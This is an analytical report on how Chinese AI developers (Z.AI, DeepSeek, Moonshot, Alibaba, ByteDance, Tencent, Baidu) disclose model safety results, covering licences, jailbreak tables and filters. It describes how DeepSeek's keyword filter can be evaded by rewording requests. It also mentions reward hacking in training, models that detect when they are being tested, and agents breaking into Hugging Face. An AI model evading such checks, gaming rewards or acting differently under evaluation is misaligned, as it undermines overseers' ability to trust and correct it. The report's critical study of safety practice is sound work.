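Only one of the safeguards Z.AI had described, the training to reject malicious tasks, came with the weights, and anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can retrain it to refuse less. Z.AI acknowledged in its launch announcement on X that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release, according to Axios.

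The company kept some control through the licence. noze describes it as almost identical to the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell software freely. Z.AI added one condition for businesses that host the model for others and have, together with their affiliates, more than $10 billion in revenue over any twelve consecutive months. These businesses must pass a Z.AI security review before any commercial use, and Z.AI decides what the review covers. Companies that build the model into a specific feature of their own product are exempt, as are those that only pass requests on to another host.

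This clause is poorly targeted as protection against hacking. It covers the largest cloud companies, which already have security staff and know who their customers are. A criminal renting a few graphics processors falls far below the threshold and would ignore the licence anyway. The clause still has some safety value, because a large host could give many people access to the model, and a review might make the host add filters first. But it also gives Z.AI some control over the companies best placed to undercut its hosted service. Z.AI sets the terms of the review, so the licence text alone does not show whether safety or limiting competition is the more important purpose.

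### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3-Flash

Z.AI handled the releases of two closely related models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, quite differently. It published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 under the plain MIT licence, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Open Source AI News*. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that some security researchers were already worried that GLM-5.2 would make advanced hacking cheaper and more accessible.

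The scores are a reasonable defence of treating the two models differently. GLM-5.2 was only about seven points behind GLM-5.3 at finding known flaws, but it was far worse at turning them into attacks. However, anyone can download GLM-5.2, which has the same base as GLM-5.3, so a well-funded group could try to repeat the extra training that made GLM-5.3 better at hacking. The GLM-5.3 weights would save such a group a lot of work and money only once they were released, so the delay still had some effect, but mainly on attackers who could not afford to do the training themselves.

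The release of GLM-5.3-Flash is harder to reconcile with Z.AI's safety delay for GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3-Flash is the smaller model, with 321 billion weights compared with 753 billion. Z.AI had let people test it under the name Ox Alpha without identifying itself as the developer. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026), published on 27 August, reports that in late August the company revealed the model was its own and released the weights at the same time. If GLM-5.3's weights came out on the 28th, people could download the smaller model before the larger one's safety delay had ended.

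Flash has the plain MIT licence, without the clause on large hosts. It may be so much weaker at hacking that it needed no special treatment, and the anonymous trial may have given Z.AI some idea of how people would use it. But the GLM-5.3 card has no cyber scores for Flash, so readers can't use it to check whether Flash is weaker. Flash's hacking ability matters because the model spread faster than GLM-5.3. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and GLM-5.3 94,403 times, according to noze. These figures may count the same person more than once, but Flash is also smaller, so it runs on cheaper hardware and more people can use it.

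### Tang Jie's letter

The delay was a brief departure from what Tang had argued all summer. At the launch of GLM-5.2 in June, he said that the path to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, "must never be enclosed by high walls", according to Invezz (2026). He developed the argument in a July internal memo, which Bloomberg reviewed. As Popa summarises it, Tang wrote that frontier AI should stay broadly accessible instead of belonging to a select few, and that real safety came from wide participation, sharing and oversight.

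An incident the same month gave this argument some support. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which then wanted to use an AI model to investigate. Safeguards on closed American frontier models blocked its requests, Axios reports, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, which has open weights. Z.AI made the same argument for GLM-5.3 in August, writing that "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces".

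But the case for openness depends on whether defenders or attackers make better use of the same tool. Defenders have to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix to every user, while an attacker needs only one machine that hasn't been updated. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to the launch on 17 August by warning about open-weight models whose cyber skills are at or near the state of the art, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. Both Brockman and Tang have a commercial interest in their positions, because OpenAI sells closed models and Tang's company benefits when developers adopt open ones.

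Z.AI accepted, by delaying GLM-5.3, that openness can be dangerous at the wrong moment. Its policy was to give defenders access before everyone else. This is compatible with Tang's memo if the head start is long enough to make a difference. It fits less well with his call for oversight, because outsiders could oversee Z.AI's decisions much better if the company published its own testers' findings.

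### ZCode and data retention

Z.AI's most visible safety news in September was that its tool ZCode had uploaded users' local code repositories without their consent. According to SemiAnalysis, ZCode was one of the first places where people could use GLM-5.3. Stan (2026) reported in *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* that Z.AI apologised and published the tool's source code. The researcher who discovered the uploads pointed out that the commit history was gone. People can use the published code to check what ZCode does now, but the commit history, which records each change to a program and its date, could have helped outsiders work out how long the uploads had gone on and whether they were deliberate.

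The incident was awkward for a company that had just offered to audit other people's code. A private repository may contain passwords and unfixed flaws, which attackers look for.

A day after Stan's report, China Daily's *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026) reported that Z.AI would add a "no data retention" option to the platform businesses use to access its models. China Daily called it one of the strictest privacy arrangements from a major Chinese provider. The option is a promise about how Z.AI handles customers' data, so it would not count as a safety result under SemiAnalysis's rule.

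## What DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun published

DeepSeek's most detailed safety report covers R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025). It did not publish safety findings until that September, with a paper in *Nature*. The findings also appear in the revised version of its technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

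SemiAnalysis found no safety result at launch for R1, though it credited DeepSeek's previous flagship, V3, with one. The revised R1 report also has safety scores for V3, but these can't be the launch result because the report compares V3 with models that did not exist when it came out in December 2024.

### R1's delay

The longest delay in SemiAnalysis's count may be R1's. SecurityLab gives that delay as 349 days without naming the model, and 349 days after R1's release is 4 January 2026. The figure would fit R1 if DeepSeek posted the revised technical report that day and SemiAnalysis did not count the Nature paper, which came out about eight months after R1's release.

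DeepSeek did at least some of the safety work after the release. It took the scores for four public benchmarks from HELM, an independent testing platform at Stanford University, and says it recorded them in April 2025. It doesn't date its own tests, so it may have run some of them before the release.

The company had already trained R1 to avoid harmful answers. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Simple rules can score mathematics and code, but not harmlessness, so Guo and colleagues collected 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and trained a separate "reward model" to tell them apart. This model scored R1's written reasoning as well as its final answer.

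DeepSeek used reward models of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. It had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing what its developers want. This short use may be one reason R1's own safeguards were weak.

### The filter on DeepSeek's service

R1's safety scores depend heavily on a filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service. The filter compares each user's message with a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3, along with a numbered set of safety standards. V3 explains whether R1's response breaks any of the standards and lists the numbers of those it breaks. The system then decides whether to withdraw the response.

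Guo and colleagues print the full instructions for V3, which contain eleven standards. Most cover familiar harms, such as advice on making weapons, encouragement of self-harm and false medical information. Others concern public order and compliance with local law. For example, a response should not explain how to get around network restrictions or "glorify counter-mainstream culture". DeepSeek's filter can therefore classify a response as unsafe even if it would not hurt anyone.

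The keyword list is the weak point in this design, because V3 reviews only conversations that match it. Asking how to build a bomb will probably trigger a review, but describing the same device as a chemistry class problem, without using any of the listed words, may not.

DeepSeek recommends that other companies offering R1 set up a similar filter, and its published instructions make this fairly easy. The advice would have been more useful in January 2025, because other companies had been able to host R1 for months by the time it appeared. The model's licence did not require them to add a filter.

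### Tests with harmful questions

The main test used DeepSeek's own set of 1,120 questions. Its staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 subjects, including terrorism, privacy, academic cheating and age discrimination, and then translated them into English. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified each answer as safe if it was relevant and pointed out the risks, unsafe if it broke ethical or safety standards, or a rejection if the model or filter simply declined to help.

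For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek randomly combined these questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates. The table gives the share of answers in two of the three groups. The remaining answers were safe.

| Model | Unsafe, plain question | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Rejected, plain question | Rejected, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 3.6% | 21.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 50.4% | 79.8% |
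| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 17.1% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 5.4% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek V3, no filter | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek V3, with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 25.4% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek R1, no filter | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek R1, with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |

The most important result is that R1 without the filter, which is the version people download, gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of questions when a jailbreak was added, and rejected almost none. DeepSeek deserves credit for publishing such a bad result about its own product, but anyone who built a service on R1 in the spring of 2025 did so without knowing it.

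The filter removes nearly all of these unsafe answers. R1's hosted service gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbroken questions than to plain ones, perhaps because the jailbreak templates contain many words on the keyword list. It achieved this mostly by declining to answer, rejecting 87.3% of the jailbroken questions. The result is also little evidence of how the service would handle an attacker who writes a jailbreak to avoid the keyword list.

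DeepSeek concludes that R1 without the filter is moderately safe, comparable to GPT-4o. That is reasonable for plain questions, where R1's unsafe rate is 25.2% and GPT-4o's is 22.0%, but not for jailbreaks, where R1's rate is almost three times as high. The comparison is somewhat unfair to R1, however, because the scores for other companies' models include any filters those companies use.

The report also attributes the weakness to open weights in general, arguing that open models such as DeepSeek's and Qwen are more exposed to jailbreaks than closed ones because a downloaded copy has no filter. The table only partly supports this. Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of the jailbroken questions, slightly fewer than GPT-4o. V3 did worse than both, but its rate was still less than half of R1's. The lack of a filter is a real problem for open models, but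 it can't explain why R1 did so much worse than V3 when neither had one.

R1's training as a reasoning model is a more likely explanation. R1 and V3 started from the same base model, and R1 was less safe on plain questions too. The difference was largest for questions about harm to people, including self-harm, threats and invasion of privacy, where the unsafe rate was 32.5% for R1 and 17.5% for V3. DeepSeek changed many things between the two models, though, so other changes may have contributed. o1, also a reasoning model, had the lowest unsafe rate under jailbreak when DeepSeek's filter wasn't used, so reasoning doesn't have to make a model unsafe.

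One of DeepSeek's conclusions is misleading. The report praises R1's handling of questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. With the filter on, R1 gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of them, a good score, but without it the rate was 28.9%, the highest of all the models tested. The praise is therefore justified for DeepSeek's own service but not for the downloaded model, which comes without the filter.

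### Public benchmarks and other languages

R1 looks much better on public benchmarks. DeepSeek averaged scores on six of them, covering subjects such as bias, fraud and child abuse. R1 with its filter scored 95.0%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 94.6% and o1 93.6%. These averages are not very informative, because nearly every model scored above 90% on five of the six tests.

The models' scores do differ clearly on the sixth test, HarmBench. R1 scored 89.3% with the filter and 35.0% without it, while the other companies' models scored between 72.7% and 84.0%. DeepSeek attributes R1's low score to questions about intellectual property. For instance, R1 wrote out the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" when asked, which HarmBench counts as unsafe. Copying song lyrics is much less dangerous than explaining how to make a weapon, so the 35.0% may exaggerate the risk. But DeepSeek gives no score with the copyright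 questions left out, so readers can't check how much those questions lowered the result.

The same test shows that R1's written reasoning can be unsafe even when its answer is safe. R1's score without the filter rose from 35.0% to 58.0% when DeepSeek hid the reasoning. A model might work through the steps of a crime in its reasoning and then refuse to describe them in its answer. Hiding the reasoning helps on a company's own service, but anyone who runs the downloaded model can read it.

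DeepSeek also translated its questions into 50 languages, making a set of 9,330. R1 scored 85.9% with the filter and 74.2% without it, compared with 88.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 75.2% for GPT-4o. A safe answer earned five points, a rejection four and an unsafe answer none, so a program that rejected every question would score 80%, more than R1 without its filter. Some models are much easier to misuse in languages that their developers tested less, but R1 scored at least 60% in every language and showed no obvious weakness of this kind.

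### What the R1 report leaves out

All of these are behavioural tests, and DeepSeek reports no dangerous-capability evaluation of R1. In its ethics statement, DeepSeek warns that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable. The tests can't measure this capability, because GPT-4o marked only whether each answer was unsafe, regardless of whether its instructions would work.

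The report also has no safety scores for the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output and released alongside it. Those models are cheaper to run and may have inherited some of R1's weaknesses.

Even so, the R1 report is a serious disclosure. It gives results with and without the filter, explains how DeepSeek marked the answers and includes comparisons unfavourable to the company. DeepSeek also checked samples of GPT-4o's marking against human judgements, and the two agreed more than 95% of the time. If DeepSeek had published the report with the model, it would have been an excellent example for other open-weight developers.

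### V3.1 and V3.2

DeepSeek did not publish this kind of report regularly. SemiAnalysis found no safety results at the launch of V3.1 in August 2025, and critics soon noticed the same omission in V3.2, released that December. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, found no safety testing or safety information in the V3.2 paper for what he called an "irreversible open release" (*DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*).

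*The problem with DeepSeek*, an article by Shakeel Hashim in the newsletter Transformer, makes the fullest case against the company. Hashim thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. He worried that some future model will be, and argued that a developer has to find this out before it publishes the weights. He cites Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. People discovered after its release that it could produce sexual images of children, and copies kept circulating after the original was taken down.

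Even if V3.2 was slightly behind the best American models, it might still carry more risk, because DeepSeek cannot refuse requests, monitor use or ban users when someone runs a downloaded copy. American companies could do all three, and they relied on these safeguards as well as on their models' limits. Hashim points out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all warned that their models were close to being able to help novices make biological weapons. This weakens a defence DeepSeek could offer, that a weaker model should be acceptable if stronger ones already tested for severe risks were.

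Hashim's claim about testing goes further than his evidence. He writes that DeepSeek "does not appear to have conducted any predeployment safety testing", but accepts that it may have run tests and kept the results private. His suspicion has some support, because DeepSeek gathered some of R1's results only after releasing the model. It is quite possible that DeepSeek released V3.2 before anyone had tested it properly.

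Hashim also worries about the political effects. If Chinese developers seem careless, American companies have an excuse to cut corners on safety, and supporters of limits on chip exports to China have a stronger argument. DeepSeek therefore has a practical reason to publish any tests it has run, since people who can't see the results may well assume it is careless.

### V4

DeepSeek's report on its next flagship, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes preview versions of two open-weight models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion weights and V4-Flash with 284 billion. The report has more than fifty pages and includes sections on memory storage, Chinese writing, web search and office work, but its table of contents lists none on safety. SemiAnalysis found no safety results for the V4 family at launch.

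The lack of a safety section matters more for V4 than it did for V3.2, because V4 is much more capable. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning was about three to six months behind the best models. In the company's internal agent tests, V4-Pro outperformed Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had tested at length for severe risks, and came close to Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek also released the model's weights publicly.

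These capability claims are not evidence that V4 was dangerous. Skill at office work and programming is different from knowledge of how to grow a pathogen, and Anthropic may have judged Sonnet 4.5 safe enough even without its safeguards. But DeepSeek compared V4 with American models in great detail on mathematics, coding and general knowledge, so it clearly had the staff and equipment to run extensive tests. A toxicity or jailbreak score is much cheaper to produce than most of the results DeepSeek did report, so cost does not convincingly explain why it left them out.

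Outsiders have sometimes published safety results for DeepSeek's models much faster than DeepSeek has. The company released V4.1 Flash on 17 October 2026, and by 28 October the Beijing group Fangcun AI had published results from 34 safety evaluations of it, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Fangcun received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. If a small outside group can do this in eleven days, a developer with access to the model before launch should be able to publish some results on launch day.

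### Moonshot

Moonshot released Kimi K2, its 2025 flagship, in July 2025. Its technical report, published the same month, included a table of red-team results, which counts as a behavioural safety evaluation. The table appeared at most a few weeks after the model's release, compared with about eight months for DeepSeek's R1 evaluation.

A test of K2 is a poor guide to the models that followed. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, with 1.1 trillion weights and the ability to direct up to 300 agents in parallel, according to White's *Eight Days in China*. Besides giving harmful answers, as a chatbot can, a group of agents can delete someone's files or split a harmful task into pieces that each look harmless. Moonshot would need different tests to find these additional failures.

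K2.6 may also be harder to test than K2 was. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the lab Neo Research found that K2.6 and other models could tell when they were being evaluated.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. Z.AI's model card for GLM-5.3 gives hacking scores for K3, but these are a poor substitute for a result from Moonshot because Z.AI is a competitor.

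Concordia AI noted in October 2026 that Moonshot had restricted offensive cyber use of its models. These safeguards may well prevent some attacks, but they are not test results.

### MiniMax and StepFun

It is unclear how much MiniMax and StepFun have published, because SemiAnalysis gave only a combined total of 20 results for the five start-ups. Z.AI has had results every year since 2022, so it must account for at least five. DeepSeek's V3 is a sixth, and R1 and Kimi K2 also seem to meet the rule. The other twelve could belong to any of the five companies.

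MiniMax's total excludes any results it gave only to investors, which SemiAnalysis counted separately. The company still has time to publish a safety report on M4, its newest model, before anyone can download the weights.

The table below lists the main releases. "Unconfirmed" means that the company may or may not have published a safety result.

| Company | Model | Released | Safety result | Delay |
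|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 | December 2024 | Yes, according to SemiAnalysis | None |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | Harmful questions, jailbreaks, bias, 50 languages | About 8 months to the Nature paper |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 | August 2025 | None at launch | Later result unconfirmed |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | December 2025 | None in the launch paper | Later result unconfirmed |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro and V4-Flash | First half of 2026 | None at launch | Later result unconfirmed |
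| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Red-team table | Less than a month |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| MiniMax | M4 | 4 December 2026 | Unconfirmed | Weights not yet released |
| StepFun | Step series | 2025 and 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

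## What Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu published

Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu made 540 of the 857 releases that SemiAnalysis counted, but only 11 of the 540 have a safety result. Alibaba has seven, ByteDance two, and Tencent and Baidu one each. The easiest result to identify is a table in Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), which shows how often one Alibaba model gave harmful answers. Alibaba's launch documents for some later, much more capable models contain less about safety.

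### Where Alibaba's 238 releases come from

Alibaba makes each generation of Qwen in many sizes, from models that fit on a phone to models that need a rack of servers. The Qwen2 report has scores for nine versions of Qwen1.5, with between 0.5 and 110 billion weights, and for five versions of Qwen2. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes eight more. Alibaba usually publishes each size as both a base model, which only continues a text, and an instruction-tuned model, which answers questions. If SemiAnalysis counted both, these three generations would make up about 44 releases, nearly a fifth of Alibaba's total.

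Specialised models add to the number. To prepare training data for Qwen3, for example, Alibaba used Qwen2.5-VL to read text from PDF files, Qwen2.5-Math to write mathematical material and Qwen2.5-Coder to write code. It also gives dated names to snapshots of its hosted models, such as Qwen-Max-0428. A count of named releases would include two snapshots separately even if they differ very little.

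A safety result for the largest Qwen3 model is weak evidence about the small ones. Alibaba trained six of the eight Qwen3 models by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The small model may learn the larger one's refusals, but only if its training examples include requests that the larger model refuses.

Alibaba published safety scores for only the largest of the five Qwen2 sizes, although the Qwen2 report gives mathematics and coding scores for all five. Testing the safety of every size would not be especially difficult, because a tester could put the same harmful questions to each.

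### The Qwen2 safety table

Alibaba tested Qwen2-72B-Instruct on requests about illegal behaviour, fraud, pornography and privacy. It collected prompts that tend to work as jailbreaks, used them in several languages, and measured the share of harmful responses. It compared the model with GPT-4 and with Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

| Subject | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | GPT-4 | Mixtral-8x22B |
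|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal behaviour | 0.00% | 0.00% | 6.87% |
| Fraud | 2.41% | 3.40% | 8.49% |
| Pornography | 22.91% | 23.63% | 33.82% |
| Privacy | 2.47% | 3.37% | 15.03% |

The table only weakly supports Alibaba's conclusion that Qwen2 does better than GPT-4. The two models tie on illegal behaviour, and Qwen2's lead on the other subjects is less than one percentage point. The safety section does not give the number of prompts. If 1,000 of them were about fraud, GPT-4 would have given about 34 harmful answers and Qwen2 about 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Qwen2's advantage over Mixtral is much larger and more convincing.

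All the models score poorly on pornography. Alibaba acknowledges that its own model needs to improve and adds that even people find this material hard to classify.

The table reports a fairly small behavioural safety evaluation, which has other limitations too. The table combines all the languages, so readers can't see whether the model is easier to misuse in Thai than in English. Alibaba counts refusals as safe, so a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would get a perfect score. The four subjects do not include weapons or hacking.

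DeepSeek later tested Qwen2.5 72B and found that it gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of jailbroken questions, according to the R1 report. That is a higher rate than Qwen2 had on any subject in Alibaba's table, but DeepSeek used different questions and jailbreaks, so it doesn't show that Qwen became less safe.

The Qwen2 report came out in July 2024, about a month after the models. These figures therefore count as disclosed at launch only if Alibaba had already published them when it released the models in June.

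### Qwen3 and the word "alignment"

Alibaba published its report on Qwen3 in May 2025. A table comparing the flagship with other reasoning models has scores on 23 benchmarks, five of them under the heading "Alignment Tasks". Those five measure how well the model follows instructions, writes and gives answers people like. This is narrower than the usual meaning of alignment in AI safety, which is getting a model to act as people intend, including not helping with serious harm.

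For example, the flagship scored 95.6 on Arena-Hard, ahead of OpenAI's o1 at 92.1. Arena-Hard measures which model gives the more appealing answers to difficult requests, so writing a good phishing email when asked would not lower a model's score.

None of the 23 benchmarks used for Qwen3 measures harmful answers, which is a step back from Qwen2. The lack of a multilingual safety test is particularly surprising because Qwen3 supports 119 languages, up from 29 for Qwen2.5, and Alibaba tested it on competition mathematics in 55 of them. Alibaba also already had harmful prompts in several languages from the Qwen2 evaluation.

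Alibaba labelled more than 30 trillion tokens of training data by educational value, subject and safety, and used the labels to decide what to include. This may well have made the models safer, but the report does not measure the effect. In the last stage of training, Alibaba rewarded the models for doing well on more than 20 kinds of task. The report groups these tasks under abilities such as following instructions, using tools and keeping to a format, but none of the groups covers resisting harmful requests.

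Alibaba released all the Qwen3 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change them. People who built products on the models had detailed figures for mathematics and coding, but had to run their own safety tests or rely on other people's.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT, a state-linked research institute, published security assessments of 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. These third-party results help people choose a model, but they are not disclosures by Alibaba and don't show what the company knew at launch.

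### The 2026 flagships

Alibaba unveiled Qwen3.8-Max on 2 August 2026 and released the weights within a week. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, a DeepLearning.AI article written after the weights came out, reports that Alibaba had not yet published a technical report or a model card, the documents that normally contain safety findings. At the time, the model ranked second among open-weight models on a well-known index of general ability, behind Kimi K3.

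Safety tests of Qwen3.8-Max would have to cover both the hosted model, which accepts images and video, and the downloadable one, which handles only text and has a shorter context window. A tester of the hosted model would need to check, for instance, whether a harmful request gets through when a user photographs it instead of typing it. That test wouldn't apply to the downloadable model, which lacks the protections of Alibaba's service and needs its own jailbreak tests.

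Alibaba's licence for the weights addresses safety less than Z.AI's licence for GLM-5.3, which requires the largest hosts to pass a security review. The conditions that DeepLearning.AI describes in Alibaba's licence are commercial. Large users must credit Alibaba, and companies that earn more than $50 million a year from hosting the model or from coding assistants built on it need a separate licence.

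Alibaba had kept the weights of its Max models private from the line's start in January 2025 until Qwen3.8-Max. In the launch post for the previous model, Qwen3.7-Max, Alibaba Cloud explains how it ran its capability tests, including an internal benchmark with seven kinds of simulated environment and a translation test in 55 languages. Alibaba therefore has the staff and computing power to run a basic safety test.

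Alibaba returned to closed weights with Qwen4-Max. Techkoll's *Alibaba gör Qwen4-Max allmänt tillgänglig med lägre uppgiftskostnad och cyberspärrar* (2026), an AI-written article for a Swedish news site, reports that Alibaba opened a limited preview on 11 November 2026 and made the model generally available five days later. It also reports that Alibaba said it had filtered the training data to remove skills useful for cyberattacks. Le Monde Informatique's *Alibaba lance Qwen4-Max, son nouveau modèle d’IA axé sur la performance* (2026) reports that the company announced stronger safety measures and lower costs.

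Filtering the data may not be enough, because a model that is very good at programming may develop many hacking skills without being trained on them. Only testing the model could show how well the filtering worked.

Alibaba's cost claim is much easier to check, because customers can compare it with their own bills. Techkoll reports that in the company's own test, the average cost of a task fell from 26.58 yuan with Qwen3.8-Max to 11.16 yuan with Qwen4-Max. A comparable safety claim would give both models' scores on a hacking test such as ExploitBench.

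### Qwen3Guard

Alibaba also makes Qwen3Guard, a family of filters that detect harmful text. A company that runs a chatbot can use one to check each user's message before the chatbot replies, or each reply before the user sees it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) covers filters with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion weights.

The report grades the filters by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. For example, a filter that catches 81 of 100 harmful messages and raises nine false alarms would score 85.3%. The largest Qwen3Guard filter averaged 85.0% on a set of toxic prompts in about 40 languages.

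That average is for the strict setting, which treats borderline texts as harmful. With the loose setting, which lets them through, the filter's score for Arabic falls from 88.4% to 43.5%.

Qwen3Guard is a real contribution to safety because anyone can download this filter and put it in front of an open-weight model, including one from another company. A filter can make a big difference, as DeepSeek's did for R1, but DeepSeek's runs only on the company's own service.

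But the filter's scores measure how well Qwen3Guard recognises harmful text from any source, not how often Alibaba's flagship models produce it. If a flagship gave harmful answers to 30% of jailbroken questions and the filter caught 90% of those answers, users would see harmful answers to 3% of the questions. If the flagship's own rate were 5%, they would see them for only 0.5%. The Qwen3Guard report helps estimate the share of harmful answers the filter catches, but measuring the flagship's own rate requires testing the flagship.

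The distinction could also affect Alibaba's total of seven results. SemiAnalysis's rule counts findings about a model's own harmful output, refusals or dangerous capabilities, so a filter's accuracy should not count. If SemiAnalysis counted it anyway, the three sizes of Qwen3Guard could account for three of the seven, and Alibaba would have disclosed even less about the models people talk to.

### ByteDance

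It is unclear which models ByteDance's two results belong to. The company's most visible safety step in 2026 was a new department. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* reported on 13 October that Seed, the group's AI research team, was setting up a unit called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* listed the department among the main developments in its 15 October issue.

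The unit will work on specifications for how models should behave, safety assessments, alignment training, protective mechanisms and risk monitoring, according to an internal email that the Chinese newspaper The Paper reported. Its priorities include the safety of AI agents and the risk that advanced models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies test for these dangers in dangerous-capability evaluations, which are rare in China.

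Seed began by advertising for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Ten is a small number for a company whose Doubao app has hundreds of millions of users. Seed also promised the safety team computing power comparable to what its frontier model teams get, though outsiders will find this hard to check. The computing power could matter more than the headcount, since testing agents on long tasks takes a lot of it.

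AsiaOne calls the announcement a rare public disclosure of a major Chinese developer's work on frontier safety. The announcement says that ByteDance is doing this work but contains no findings about any model. Seed said it would seek independent testing and work with universities, and the email mentions cooperation with outside evaluators. Neither account includes a commitment to publish the evaluators' findings.

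ByteDance announced the department within a week of SemiAnalysis's count, but the count probably did not prompt it, because the company was evidently already reorganising its safety work that summer. TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) had reported in August that ByteDance had created a separate top-level department for AI data and safety, alongside Seed and Douyin.

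Seed also develops generative media, such as video models, which need their own tests. The most obvious danger of a video generator is a convincing fake of a real person. A tester might upload photographs of strangers, ask for clips of them taking bribes, and record how often the model complies. Chatbot toxicity scores and hacking benchmarks don't measure this risk. The new department could cover it under its general work on misuse, though its stated priorities are agents and weapons.

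### Tencent

Tencent has some of China's best-known security researchers, whose work is easy to mistake for disclosure about Tencent's own models.

Tencent's Xuanwu Lab was a partner in the GLM-5.3 project, in which Z.AI used its GLM models to look for flaws in other people's software. This work may have made a lot of software safer, but it provides no information about Tencent's Hy models. If Xuanwu Lab tried to jailbreak Hy4 and Tencent published the success rate, that would be a model-specific safety result.

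Tencent promised system cards for Hy4, so it may already have begun to publish more. Hy4 came out too late for SemiAnalysis's count, but one refusal rate in a card would raise Tencent's number of results from one to two. A card that covers only the model's uses and limits would not change the number.

### Baidu

Baidu turned to open weights in June 2025, when it released Ernie 4.5. A business that downloads the model runs it without Baidu's filters, so it needs to know how Ernie behaves without them.

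It is unclear whether Baidu's one result dates from before or after this change. If the result describes an older hosted model, it is little help to someone deciding whether to build a children's homework helper on Ernie 4.5.

### General statements and model results

The large companies often make general claims about safety that are stronger than their published results can support. In May 2026, Alibaba announced that the Chinese version of its Model Studio platform had built-in safety governance, "ensuring that autonomously operating agents always remain within defined" limits. "Always" is a very strong claim for this kind of software. Alibaba could support a weaker one by giving agents 1,000 tasks on a computer with one forbidden folder and publishing how often they opened it.

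ByteDance has made more modest statements. Seed wrote in its recruitment post that safety and alignment will determine whether models can be deployed at scale. If ByteDance does decide releases this way, it must have tests and some idea of what counts as a failure. It could publish both with the next Doubao model, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

### Why the large companies disclose less

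The large companies' rate is low partly because they released many small variants. They averaged 135 releases each, compared with 63 for the start-ups. With the same 11 results between them but only 63 releases each, their rate would be 4.3% instead of 2.0%, which would close about half of the gap with the start-ups' 6.3%.

Alibaba's low percentage is largely due to its 238 releases, since its seven results are more than the start-ups' average of four. The number of releases is a much weaker explanation for ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, which have only four results between them for 302 releases. Baidu has just one result, even though it made fewer releases than the average start-up.

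Keeping models closed may explain some of the remaining difference, but not all of it. A developer that releases weights often writes a technical report to help people use them, and the report is a natural place for safety scores. A company that offers its model mainly through an app, as ByteDance does with Doubao, has less reason to write one. But Alibaba left safety scores out of its long report on the open Qwen3 models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their flagships closed and publish some of the most detailed safety tests of any developer.

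The companies may also have given test results to Chinese regulators without publishing them. This could help explain why all nine publish so little, but not why the large ones publish less than the start-ups. Start-ups with public chatbots deal with the same regulators. Private results might not fill the most serious gaps. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT found that Chinese safety benchmarks focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones emphasise frontier risks and malicious use.

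Large companies might also be more cautious about publishing because a bad jailbreak score could embarrass a group that sells cloud services to banks, while a start-up may gain more from researchers' attention. This explanation is plausible but has little direct evidence behind it. Z.AI's regular reporting may also account for much of the start-ups' lead.

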